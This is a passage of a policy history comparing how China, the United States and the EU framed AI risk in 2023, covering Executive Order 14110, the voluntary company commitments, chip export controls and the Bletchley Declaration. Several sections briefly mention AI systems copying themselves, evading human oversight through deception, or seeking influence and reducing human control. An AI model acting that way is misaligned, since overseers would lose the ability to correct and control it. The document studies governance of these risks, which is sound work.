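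But the claim is wrong about the record as a whole. It doesn't explain why, between April and July, the CAC dropped demands that had made the draft hard to comply with. A government that cared only about control would have had no reason to exempt research or promise developers more computing power and data. The claim also leaves out personal data. TC260's draft required companies to have consent or another lawful basis before training on personal information, and to let users opt their conversations out of training within four clicks of the main screen. Most of the 31 risks would count as consumer protection issues in any country.

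Human control is the weakest of the counterexamples. China's diplomats emphasized it abroad, including in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi announced that October. At home it appeared only in the word "controllability" in the ethics rules and in the item on autonomous systems, and the rules' Article 5 lets the developer's own committee decide whether a project is on the list.

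## The United States from January to October 2023: voluntary commitments and Executive Order 14110

Congress passed no law on frontier AI in 2023, and the United States had no equivalent of the CAC. The White House instead relied on voluntary guidance, meetings, promises from companies and, on October 30, an executive order that drew on the Defense Production Act of 1950. American officials had long worried about biased algorithms and about China. During these ten months they also began to worry about harm that the most capable models might help people cause, or might cause on their own.

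The year's first official text was the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), released on January 26 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards. In 2020, long before ChatGPT, Congress had told NIST to write guidance on AI risk. The press release, reprinted in Dark Reading's *NIST Risk Management Framework Aims to Improve Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describes the framework as guidance for voluntary use. A company that follows it assigns responsibility for AI risk, identifies who might be harmed, tests for those harms and decides how to address them.

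NIST sorted harms by who suffers them. JD Supra's summary, *NIST Releases New AI Risk Management Framework*, lists harms to people first: threats to their liberties, safety and economic opportunity, discrimination against groups, and reduced access to democracy and education. It then lists harms to organizations (interrupted business, security breaches and lost reputation) and to wider systems such as global finance and the natural environment. There is no separate category for hostile states. NIST advised developers to stop work safely where "catastrophic risks" were present until they could manage them, but it gave no test for recognizing those risks.

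### May: a meeting and a hearing

On May 4 Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. President Biden joined briefly. The White House (2023) summary lists risks to "safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs, and democratic values". *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (Harris, 2023) also begins with safety and security, followed by civil rights, privacy and trust in democracy. Neither text explains what "safety" covers. Officials asked the companies to follow the NIST framework and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, both voluntary.

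Twelve days later, a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's head of privacy; and Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor who often criticizes AI companies. The hearing set out a choice that the White House soon had to make, but it did not produce an official position, because senators speak for themselves and the witnesses were not officials.

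The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), begins with a clone of the voice of the chair, Richard Blumenthal, reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Blumenthal then listed the harms people had already seen: disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women, fraud by impersonation, voice cloning and deepfakes. His "biggest nightmare" was that millions of workers would lose their jobs. He read out an earlier statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied about jobs, and Marcus remarked that Altman had still not named his worst fear and that it probably wasn't employment. The idea of losing control of AI was evidently still unfamiliar to at least one of the senators leading on the subject.

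Altman suggested that the government might license and test models "above a threshold of capabilities" before their release. These rules would apply because of what a model could do, regardless of who used it. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate specific uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, rather than the technology itself. The European Commission's proposal took the same approach.

### The voluntary commitments of July and September

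On July 21, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. The text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), sets no penalties for breaking them. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on much the same issues came into force, and the administration described the commitments as "only a first step" toward binding obligations.

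The first commitment was to red-team new models, which means having testers try to make a model do harmful things. The companies agreed to pay particular attention to five subjects, in this order:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making it easier for a beginner to develop a weapon
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software
- the effects of connecting models to tools and other systems, including control of physical equipment
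- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

Discrimination came last, although it had been one of the main harms in the Blueprint, published nine months earlier. The Blueprint had not focused on any of the first four subjects. Discrimination received more attention elsewhere in the commitments, where the companies promised to research bias and privacy and publish reports on their models' effects on fairness. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

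The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Excluding existing products suited the companies, but it also fitted the concern that the next frontier model may have abilities nobody has yet tested.

Eight more companies joined on September 12, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Some of them were unlikely to build the world's strongest model, so the July wording might have committed them to very little testing. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than the company's own best. It keeps the five subjects in the same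 order, but only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", so a maker of image software could reasonably conclude that it did not need to test for knowledge of pathogens.

### Chips and a rival's army

The administration also imposed binding rules on sales to China while it sought voluntary commitments from American companies. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export the most advanced AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China. The rules identified restricted chips by their processing power and the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading supplier, soon offered Chinese customers versions that exchanged data more slowly and so fell outside the rules. On October 17, 2023, the department closed this gap by dropping the data speed test and using only processing power, both in total and relative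 to the chip's size. It also extended the license requirement to more countries, partly to prevent resale to China.

The department justified both sets of rules mainly by citing the Chinese military's use of AI and supercomputers. It said that advanced chips could help China develop weapons of mass destruction, run autonomous military systems and make faster decisions in war. It also mentioned surveillance and human rights abuses. The military danger does not depend on any fault in the technology, so on this view the only remedy is to keep the rival behind. Better testing makes a chatbot safer for the public, but a more reliable targeting system in a rival's hands would be more dangerous to the United States.

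The same chips also train ordinary chatbots, so controls justified on military grounds also held back a civilian industry. American officials partly acknowledged a broader aim. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said in September 2022 that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the controls as an attempt to stop Beijing from dominating AI research and development. In August 2023, Biden also signed an order limiting American investment in Chinese AI with potential military and intelligence uses, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*.

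### Executive Order 14110: which models it covered

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It opens by listing harms that irresponsible use of AI could cause or worsen: fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and "risks to national security". National security comes last in that list, but the first of the order's eight principles is that AI must be safe and secure. That principle singles out biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and the order's duties on developers follow from it.

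Those duties apply to what the order calls a dual-use foundation model. Section 3(k) defines this as a model that meets five conditions. It is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which the model learns from raw material such as text without people labeling it. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, another word for its adjustable numbers. It works across a wide range of contexts. And it performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The drafters gave three examples of such a risk:

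- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many possible targets
- permitting the "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation

Section 3(k) states that a model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. A user with a copy of the weights can often remove such safeguards.

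The third example is the closest any of the three governments had come to putting loss of control into a legal text. The evader could be a model that deceives its own developers, or a person who uses a model to hide something from the authorities. The first reading is more likely, because the other two examples already cover people misusing a model and because it matches how researchers described the problem. No Chinese rule of 2023 contained anything similar.

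### What companies had to report

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to require reports from any company developing such a model or showing an intent to develop one. A company had to describe its current and planned training, how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers, who owned and held the model's weights, and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests and describe what it had done to make the model safer.

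NIST had 270 days to write guidance on how to run these tests. Until then, companies had to share the results of any tests they had done on certain subjects, which closely follow the July commitments with one large difference:

| Subject | Commitments of July 2023 | Order, until NIST's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological | Biological |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting software flaws | The same |
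| Tools | Use of tools and control of physical systems | Use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events |
| Self-replication | Copying itself | Self-replication or spread |
| Society | Bias, discrimination and similar risks | Not listed |

The interim list no longer included bias and covered only dangers that could become security or catastrophic risks. NIST could have restored it, since the order's definition of red-teaming includes the search for discriminatory outputs.

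The definition depends on what a model can do, which nobody can know for certain before training it. Biden's drafters therefore used training compute as a stand-in until the Commerce Department chose other criteria:

- **General models:** more than 10^26 operations.
- **Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA:** more than 10^23 operations.
- **Computing clusters:** machines in one data center, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

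The order's general compute threshold was more than 300 times the compute used to train GPT-3. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* interpreted it as covering models significantly more powerful than GPT-4, and Scientific American expected it to cover the next version of OpenAI's GPT. Like the July commitments, the threshold did not apply to existing products.

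The compute threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, at about a third of GPT-3's compute. A model that predicts how proteins behave can be much smaller than a good chatbot and still be useful to someone designing a pathogen. Such a model does not obviously fit the definition, which calls for broad data and a wide range of contexts, but the interim rule explicitly included it. The drafters were apparently more worried about missing a dangerous biological model than about keeping the rule consistent with the definition.

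Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a cluster above the third threshold had to report its location and total computing power, even if they trained no model on it. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would take about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs use only part of a machine's theoretical capacity, and at one third of capacity the same job would take about five weeks. The government could therefore use the cluster rule to find where someone could train a reportable model in a matter of weeks. The rule was much less useful for models trained on biological data, because the same cluster at full capacity could reach their threshold of 10^23 operations in 17 minutes, and far smaller machines could reach it in a few days.

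The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. The stated reason was hacking from abroad. The proposal was also relevant to a weakness in the chip controls, since a Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips might still rent time on them.

### The Defense Production Act, and biology beyond the model

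Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make private companies hand over test results. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War so that the government could steer industry in support of national defense, and the Act lets the government demand information from companies. The order justifies the reports as a way to ensure a continuous supply of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for defense and critical infrastructure.

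This was a stretch for a law about supplies, and The New Atlantis' *A President's Council On Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argued that it "surely strains the law's intent". It was also a fragile basis, and Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to CounselStack. Under this law, the administration had to present frontier models as a matter of national defense to reach their developers at all, which gave it a reason to put security first whatever its officials cared about most.

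Section 4.4 covered both AI models and the purchase of synthetic DNA, which companies sell by mail. Someone who gets a recipe for a pathogen from a chatbot still needs the genetic material to make a biological weapon. The order required the White House science office to write a framework for screening these purchases, and agencies that fund life-science research had to make their grantees buy from suppliers that followed it. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how AI might help people make CBRN weapons and to recommend ways of regulating the models concerned. The Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

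### Workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy

Four of the order's eight principles concern harms to people that AI can cause without any unusual capability, and Sections 6 to 9 give agencies tasks on the same subjects. On workers, Biden said that employers should not use AI to undermine rights, worsen jobs or watch staff too closely, and that workers should have a say, including through collective bargaining. On civil rights, he said that his administration would not tolerate AI that further disadvantaged people who already lacked equal opportunity, and cited hiring, housing and health care. Consumers were to keep all their existing protections, since companies using AI still had to obey the law. On privacy, he said that AI makes it easier to work out sensitive facts about people, including where they go and what they want, from scattered data.

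These parts cover far more of ordinary life than the reporting rules do, and they apply to weak systems as well as strong ones. But they mostly direct federal agencies to issue guidance, study problems and enforce existing laws. They do not require developers of frontier models to report their tests for racial bias.

The strongest protection for individuals covered the government's own use of AI. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) describes draft guidance for federal agencies that the White House budget office released on November 1. Before using AI in ways that affect people's rights or safety, for example in policing, immigration or benefits, an agency would have to assess the system's impact, consult the public and offer people a way to appeal. The draft was open for comment and not yet binding.

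### Harris widens "existential"

Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on the same day, a day before joining the British summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration. The speech stated an official position but had no legal force. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) began with the dangers that the summit's hosts had in mind, saying that AI might enable cyberattacks on a new scale or help create biological weapons that endangered millions of lives. She said people called these threats existential because they could endanger "the very existence of humanity".

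Harris then asked whether other harms were not also existential for the people who suffer them. Her examples were an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father in prison because facial recognition software misidentified him. She also called a flood of disinformation existential for democracy. She concluded that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals.

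Harris's argument stretches the word "existential", which usually describes risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. A wrongful arrest is not such a risk, however terrible it is for the person arrested. Harris surely knew this, but her purpose was political. She wanted to stop governments from treating present harms as a distraction from larger ones, and the comparison fitted an executive order that dealt with both.

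Harris did not mention loss of control in the speech. Both threats to humanity she named come from people misusing AI, even though the order Biden had signed two days earlier included evasion of human control. She also made a stronger case for binding law than the order could. She called the companies' commitments a minimum and asked Congress to legislate, saying history showed that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology firms put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing and the stability of democracies.

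Harris also announced the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department was setting up inside NIST. According to the White House, the institute would write guidelines and run evaluations to find and reduce dangerous capabilities. It would also advise regulators on labeling AI-generated content, discrimination, transparency and privacy, so its work was also meant to reflect the full spectrum of risks. The Commerce Department put more emphasis on advanced models. The New York Sun's *In the Name of ‘Safety’ and ‘Trust,’ Biden Embraces Global Technopanic* quotes the department as saying that the institute would lead on safety "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The announcement did not give the institute power to make companies submit models.

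### Did believers in extreme risks write the order?

Some critics thought that people preoccupied with catastrophe had captured American AI policy. Much of the evidence concerns Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long supported work on catastrophic risk from AI. Its main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Following a Politico investigation, Lazzaro (2023) reported in *Fortune* that the foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND, a research institute with large grants from the foundation, had helped to draft Executive Order 14110.

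Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, made the same charge in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Citing Politico, Cruz wrote that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" drafts and worked especially on Section 4. He added that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to the Senate in September 2023, and that Matheny was a trustee of the body overseeing Anthropic. The letter is partisan, dates from an election campaign, and is wrong on at least one point. Cruz described the reporting duty as covering every company that considered developing an AI model, but the interim thresholds excluded nearly all of them.

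A RAND spokesperson told Politico that RAND had given initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. In a statement quoted in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), the spokesperson said that RAND's job is to do research and share it. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI who came from a Georgetown center that Open Philanthropy funded, told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper conceded that such ties do not prove that donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

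According to a profile, *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the order's creation, worried most about AI's effect on "our ability to tell what's real and what's not", a concern about disinformation rather than catastrophic risk. The main subjects of the reporting duty had also appeared in the July commitments, so they did not originate in whatever RAND wrote for the order. The evidence supports the claim that people worried about catastrophic risk had considerable influence over Section 4, but it does not show that they wrote the order as a whole, much of which deals with subjects they had not made their priority.

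Chen (2023), policy director at the research group Data & Society, made a subtler criticism from the left in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*. He accepted that the order addressed harms in housing, work and education, but objected to placing everything under the heading of safety. He feared this would turn problems such as constant surveillance and workers' loss of power into matters of audits and reporting forms. Harris's speech partly addresses this objection, because she explicitly counted harms to individuals as safety problems. But Chen was concerned with remedies, and the order did rely mostly on guidance, tests and reports.

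### Reporting without a safety standard

Other critics thought the order did too little about dangerous models. A commentary in DC Journal pointed out that companies did not have to run red-team tests on high-risk models and only had to report the results of those they chose to run. The order also set no minimum standard for the safeguards they adopted afterwards. Federal News Network's *Red Teams, watermarks and GPUs* asked what the government could do if a test showed that a model was dangerous.

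The order's text supports the critics. The interim rule calls for the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had done no such testing had no results to report. Section 4.2 gives officials no power to delay a release. Some contemporary accounts, including Understanding AI's, reported that companies would have to carry out tests, and the administration's publicity encouraged that impression. Its fact sheet, quoted in The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023), called the measures "the most significant actions ever taken by any government" on AI safety.

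The order went no further partly because Biden had no power to do much more. CSIS observed that Congress's failure to agree on legislation had left the administration to rely on executive authority. A law for gathering information from industry is a poor basis for a licensing system like the one Altman had suggested. The science was also unsettled. The July commitments had described the testing of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", so officials who wanted to set a pass mark in October 2023 would have had to invent one. The order told NIST to work on the tests first, and asked Homeland Security to study CBRN risks before recommending rules on them.

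These are good reasons for starting with information, but in the meantime the order itself did not let the government stop the release of a dangerous model. If a company had reported under the order in 2024 that its new model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, officials would have had to persuade the company to hold the model back or find another law that let them stop it.

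## Statements to the world from July to November 2023

From July to November 2023, China, the United States and the EU also described AI risk to one another and to the rest of the world, in texts that were not legally binding.

| Date in 2023 | Event or text | Kind | China | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 18 | UN Security Council debate | Speeches | Spoke | Spoke | No seat |
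| October 18 | Global AI Governance Initiative | One government's proposal | Author | No part | No part |
| October 30 | G7 Hiroshima principles and code | Voluntary guidance for companies | Outside the G7 | Joined | Joined |
| November 1 | Bletchley Declaration | Negotiated declaration | Joined | Joined | Joined |
| November 2 | Statement on safety testing | Chair's summary | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
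| February, revised in November | Declaration on military AI | Political declaration | Did not join | Author | Most member states joined |
| November 15 | Biden–Xi meeting | Promise of talks | Took part | Took part | Not present |

### The Security Council, July 18

Britain convened the UN Security Council's first debate on AI. The official record, *9381st meeting* (2023), gives an English translation of the speech by the Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun. Zhang wanted ethical rules to keep AI "from running away from us like a wild horse". He asked governments to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people could "press the pause button at critical moments".

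China's own English version, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), differs slightly and refers to a "runaway wild horse" and a "stop button". A horse that slips its reins is a stock Chinese image for anything out of control, so the phrase is less dramatic than it sounds. The stop button resembles the controls that all three governments had called for before 2023. Zhang did not explain who would press the button, or whether it would work on a system that resisted.

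One of Zhang's five points dealt partly with control. He listed privacy, false information, inequality and jobs among the concerns AI was already causing, and singled out misuse by terrorists and extremists as a significant threat to peace. Much of the rest of his statement was about access to the technology. He accused "certain developed countries" of seeking "technological hegemony", building "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing the progress of others. The Chinese mission's English version says "a certain developed country", and the South China Morning Post's *China hits out at ‘a certain country’* also quoted the singular, which left little doubt that he meant the United States. He also wanted countries to be free to govern AI according to "their own national conditions". The CAC had published its Interim Measures five days earlier.

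The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, spoke next and warned that AI could spread disinformation, amplify bias and inequality, help hackers and worsen human rights abuses. He said no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". He did not name a country, but the US government had criticized Chinese surveillance for years. He cited the NIST framework and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as evidence of American action, though neither was binding.

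DeLaurentis did not mention loss of control or biological weapons, though three days later the White House announced company promises to test for biological risks and self-replication. From these two speeches alone, China seemed more worried than the United States about controlling AI. The setting does not explain the American omission, because other speakers at the same meeting discussed existential risk. UN Secretary-General António Guterres relayed warnings of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" from AI's creators, and Mozambique's representative proposed a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged.

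### China's Global AI Governance Initiative, October 18

Xi Jinping announced the initiative in Beijing at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure program. The full text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), opens with three general paragraphs. They describe AI's risks as "unpredictable", ask countries to put equal emphasis on development and security, and call for rules based on broad consensus. Eleven proposals follow:

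1. AI should increase human wellbeing, "on the premise of ensuring social security" and respecting people's rights and interests.
2. Suppliers of AI should respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. Nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's social system and social order.
3. Countries should work together against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organized criminals. Major countries especially should be prudent with military AI.
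4. All countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and should share it under open-source terms. China opposes ideological lines, "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures".
5. Governments should test AI according to levels of risk and manage it by tier and category. Developers should make AI more explainable and predictable, and keep it always "under human control".
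6. Laws should protect privacy and personal data.
7. Developers should avoid bias and discrimination, including by ethnicity, belief, nationality and gender.
8. Countries should set up ethical review and make clear who is accountable.
9. International rules should come from wide participation and consensus, with respect for national differences.
10. Countries should use AI technology itself to prevent AI risks.
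11. Developing countries should have more say, and the UN should discuss creating an international institution to govern AI.

The second proposal extends China's domestic concern with social stability to the rest of the world. Under it, an American company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public would have to obey Chinese law, including the CAC's content rules, and a foreign government that used AI to influence Chinese opinion would violate China's sovereignty. The phrase "social security" in the first proposal almost certainly means the safety of society (*anquan* again), not pensions.

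The fourth proposal is the one that most clearly responds to American policy. "Unilateral coercive measures" is Beijing's usual term for sanctions and similar restrictions, and the line about disrupting the global supply chain fits the American controls on chips. The initiative was probably not a reply to Washington's tightening of those controls the day before, because Zhang had made the same complaint in July and the foreign ministry had made it in its ethics paper of November 2022. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports that the ministry responded directly to the new rules in a separate statement, where it accused the United States of violating the principles of competition and a market economy.

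In the ninth and eleventh proposals, China responds to the United States less directly. China has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and many partners among developing countries, so it had good reason to prefer the UN to the G7, which it does not belong to.

The call for open-source AI also served China's interests, since Chinese companies could build on models that American firms had published. But the call is hard to reconcile with the fifth proposal, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can no longer withdraw the model or stop people from using it. Beijing did not address this conflict, define its levels of risk, or mention general-purpose models, biological weapons or catastrophic harm.

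The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued the same day, summarizes the initiative and is useful evidence of what the ministry wanted others to notice. The core components it lists include a people-centered approach, opposition to exclusive groups, risk-based testing, a UN institution and help for developing countries. The spokesperson wanted AI to be "controllable", but left out the initiative's sentence on human control and its references to terrorism, privacy and discrimination.

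### The G7 Hiroshima process, October 30

The G7 consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada, and the EU takes part in its meetings. Japan chaired the group in 2023 and started a series of talks on AI called the Hiroshima AI Process, after the city where the leaders met in May. On October 30, the day Biden signed his executive order, the G7 leaders endorsed eleven guiding principles and a longer code of conduct, both voluntary, for organizations that develop the most advanced AI systems.

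Under the principles, developers should identify and reduce risks before and after release, publish their systems' capabilities and limits, report incidents, protect model weights and help users recognize AI-generated content. The code adds a list of risks to test for, including CBRN weapons, offensive hacking, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias, and threats to democracy and human rights. Most of this list appears in much the same order in the American companies' July commitments.

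The code is therefore early evidence that the EU accepted a list that included catastrophic risks, although its own draft law had classified AI by use. It is weaker evidence of the EU's own priorities, because the list closely followed the American one. The G7 governments also asked developers not to build or release advanced systems in ways that undermine democratic values, a phrase that China might have read as ideological.

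Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher whom Henshall interviewed, described the American strategy as restricting rivals' access to advanced technology while coordinating with a smaller group of allies through forums such as the G7. Trager doubted that this strategy would be enough in the long term. It was close to the policy Zhang had complained about in July.

### The declaration on military AI

The State Department had released a proposed declaration on the responsible military use of AI in February 2023. DeLaurentis promoted it at the Security Council, where he said that military AI must be accountable to "a human chain of command" and that states should minimize unintended bias and accidents. The declaration does not ban any weapon. In the February version, the State Department also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions on using nuclear weapons, but it dropped that request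 from the final version in November.

About 30 governments had endorsed the declaration by November 1, and more than 40 had by the end of the month. They included Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Australia and most of the EU's other member states. China and Russia did not endorse it. Neither did the EU itself, which is unsurprising because defense is mainly a matter for its members.

The American text and the Chinese statements on military AI address different dangers. American diplomats wanted armed forces to use AI lawfully and avoid accidents, which a country can do while having the best military AI in the world. Zhang asked countries not to use AI "to seek military hegemony", and China saw the United States as the country most likely to do so. Each government's proposal would have restricted it less than the other's proposal.

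### The text of the Bletchley Declaration, November 1

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2 and circulated the draft declaration. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of catastrophic harm* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported on a version dated October 16 that attendees had received. Officials aimed to settle the wording by October 25, so ministers probably did little drafting at the summit.

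The final text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), begins with AI's benefits and its uses in daily life. The signatories then recognize a need to address human rights, fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and human oversight, and call all these issues "critically important". The declaration does not turn to frontier AI until its fourth paragraph.

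The definition in that paragraph covers the most advanced general-purpose models and also "relevant specific narrow AI" with potentially harmful capabilities. It could therefore include a small model that designs proteins. The American order similarly set a separate, lower threshold for models trained on biological data. The Bletchley text sets no threshold for training compute.

The signatories wrote that substantial risks could come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems amplifying risks such as disinformation. They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". China, the United States and the EU had never before signed the same statement on catastrophic risk from AI.

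The October draft was blunter:

| Subject | Draft of October 16 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Source of that harm | "most dangerous capabilities" | "most significant capabilities" |
| Problem of control | Systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
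| Models whose developers have a special responsibility | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |

The change in the third row matters most. The draft described an AI system that pursues power for itself, which is a specific and disputed prediction. The final wording could also cover an ordinary engineering failure, in which a system misreads its instructions, so a government could sign it without believing that an AI system might ever try to escape control.

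There is no public record of who asked for these changes. The Commission probably did not, at least not for the change on control. According to the documents that Milligan and Deutsch saw, it wanted the summit's approach to fit the EU's own legislation and to cover misuse in cyberattacks and the loss of control over advanced systems. British officials may have preferred the original words, since the UK government's press release on the declaration, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), still described the capabilities as "potentially dangerous".

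Two clauses protect each country's freedom to choose its own approach. One allows governments to classify risks "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and the other uses the same words to recognize that their policies may differ. Both clauses resemble Zhang's request in July for systems suited to "national conditions", and they let China keep its content rules. The EU and the United States also had reasons to want them, because the EU wanted to protect the law it was negotiating and the United States was relying mostly on voluntary promises.

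The declaration's duties are also light. Developers of the most powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring their safety, including through testing, and the signatories "encourage" them to be open about their plans. The signatories also resolved to support scientific research and to meet again in 2024. The declaration does not mention military AI, censorship or access to chips, the subjects on which Beijing and Washington had been attacking each other.

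### What the three representatives said there

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke in the summit's opening session on November 1. According to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), he told the summit that China would work with Western governments to manage the risk. In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), Hall and Ray wrote that he called for collaboration against unintended harms from frontier models. This call was more specific than anything in the Global AI Governance Initiative.

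Wu also repeated familiar Chinese complaints. Henshall reported that Wu said all nations "have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology", which the defense analyst Bill Drexel took as a reference to the American chip controls. Drexel added that Wu had defended the open release of models.

Xinhua, the official news agency, gave Chinese readers a different emphasis. Its *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) is mostly about the Global AI Governance Initiative, the representation of developing countries and the equal importance of development and security. It does not mention frontier models or catastrophic harm, and it does not report the declaration. Xinhua may have filed the story before the declaration came out, but its editors still chose which parts of the delegation's message to report.

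The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, shared the stage with Wu. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) said the delegates had come to address the "unique dangers of the most advanced AI", which arose from misuse and from systems that might not operate as intended. She promoted the company commitments, the executive order and the new US AI Safety Institute. Her speech, like the order, covered both misuse and control, whereas Harris had argued in London the same day that harms to individuals should also count as existential.

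Raimondo compared the summit to the nuclear age, when superpowers worked together on "global mechanisms of assurance". She also, in effect, wanted every country to keep dangerous AI "out of the wrong hands". Her own department had issued the chip controls two weeks earlier. To an American official, these positions were consistent because cooperating on safety and withholding technology both reduced the danger. Wu, however, was defending an equal right to develop the same technology.

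The EU's most senior speaker was Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, on November 2. von der Leyen (2023), in *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety* Summit, proposed four "pillars" for managing very complex AI systems:

- independent scientists with public funding and access to supercomputers
- internationally accepted procedures for testing safety
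- routine reporting of every significant incident caused by errors or misuse
- an international system of alerts

Von der Leyen drew the idea for the third pillar from aviation, where investigators publish their findings so that everyone can learn from an accident, and the fourth from cybersecurity, where early warnings limit the spread of an attack. But she also called for binding rules and for authorities with the power to intervene, "as a complement and backstop to self regulation". Raimondo, by contrast, had presented voluntary measures and reporting requirements as an important step.

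Von der Leyen said a developer's responsibility should grow with "the AI model's capability and attendant risks". This was a marked shift from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had based its duties on what a system was for. Her speech did not mention fundamental rights, privacy or discrimination, the subjects on which the EU had written most. Because she was speaking in a session on frontier AI, the omission is only weak evidence that she cared less about them, but it shows that the EU's message could change with the audience, as China's did.

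### The smaller group on the second day

On November 2 the UK government, as chair, published a further statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). It lists ten countries, including the United States but not China, along with the EU and ten AI companies and developers. The participants recognized the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society.

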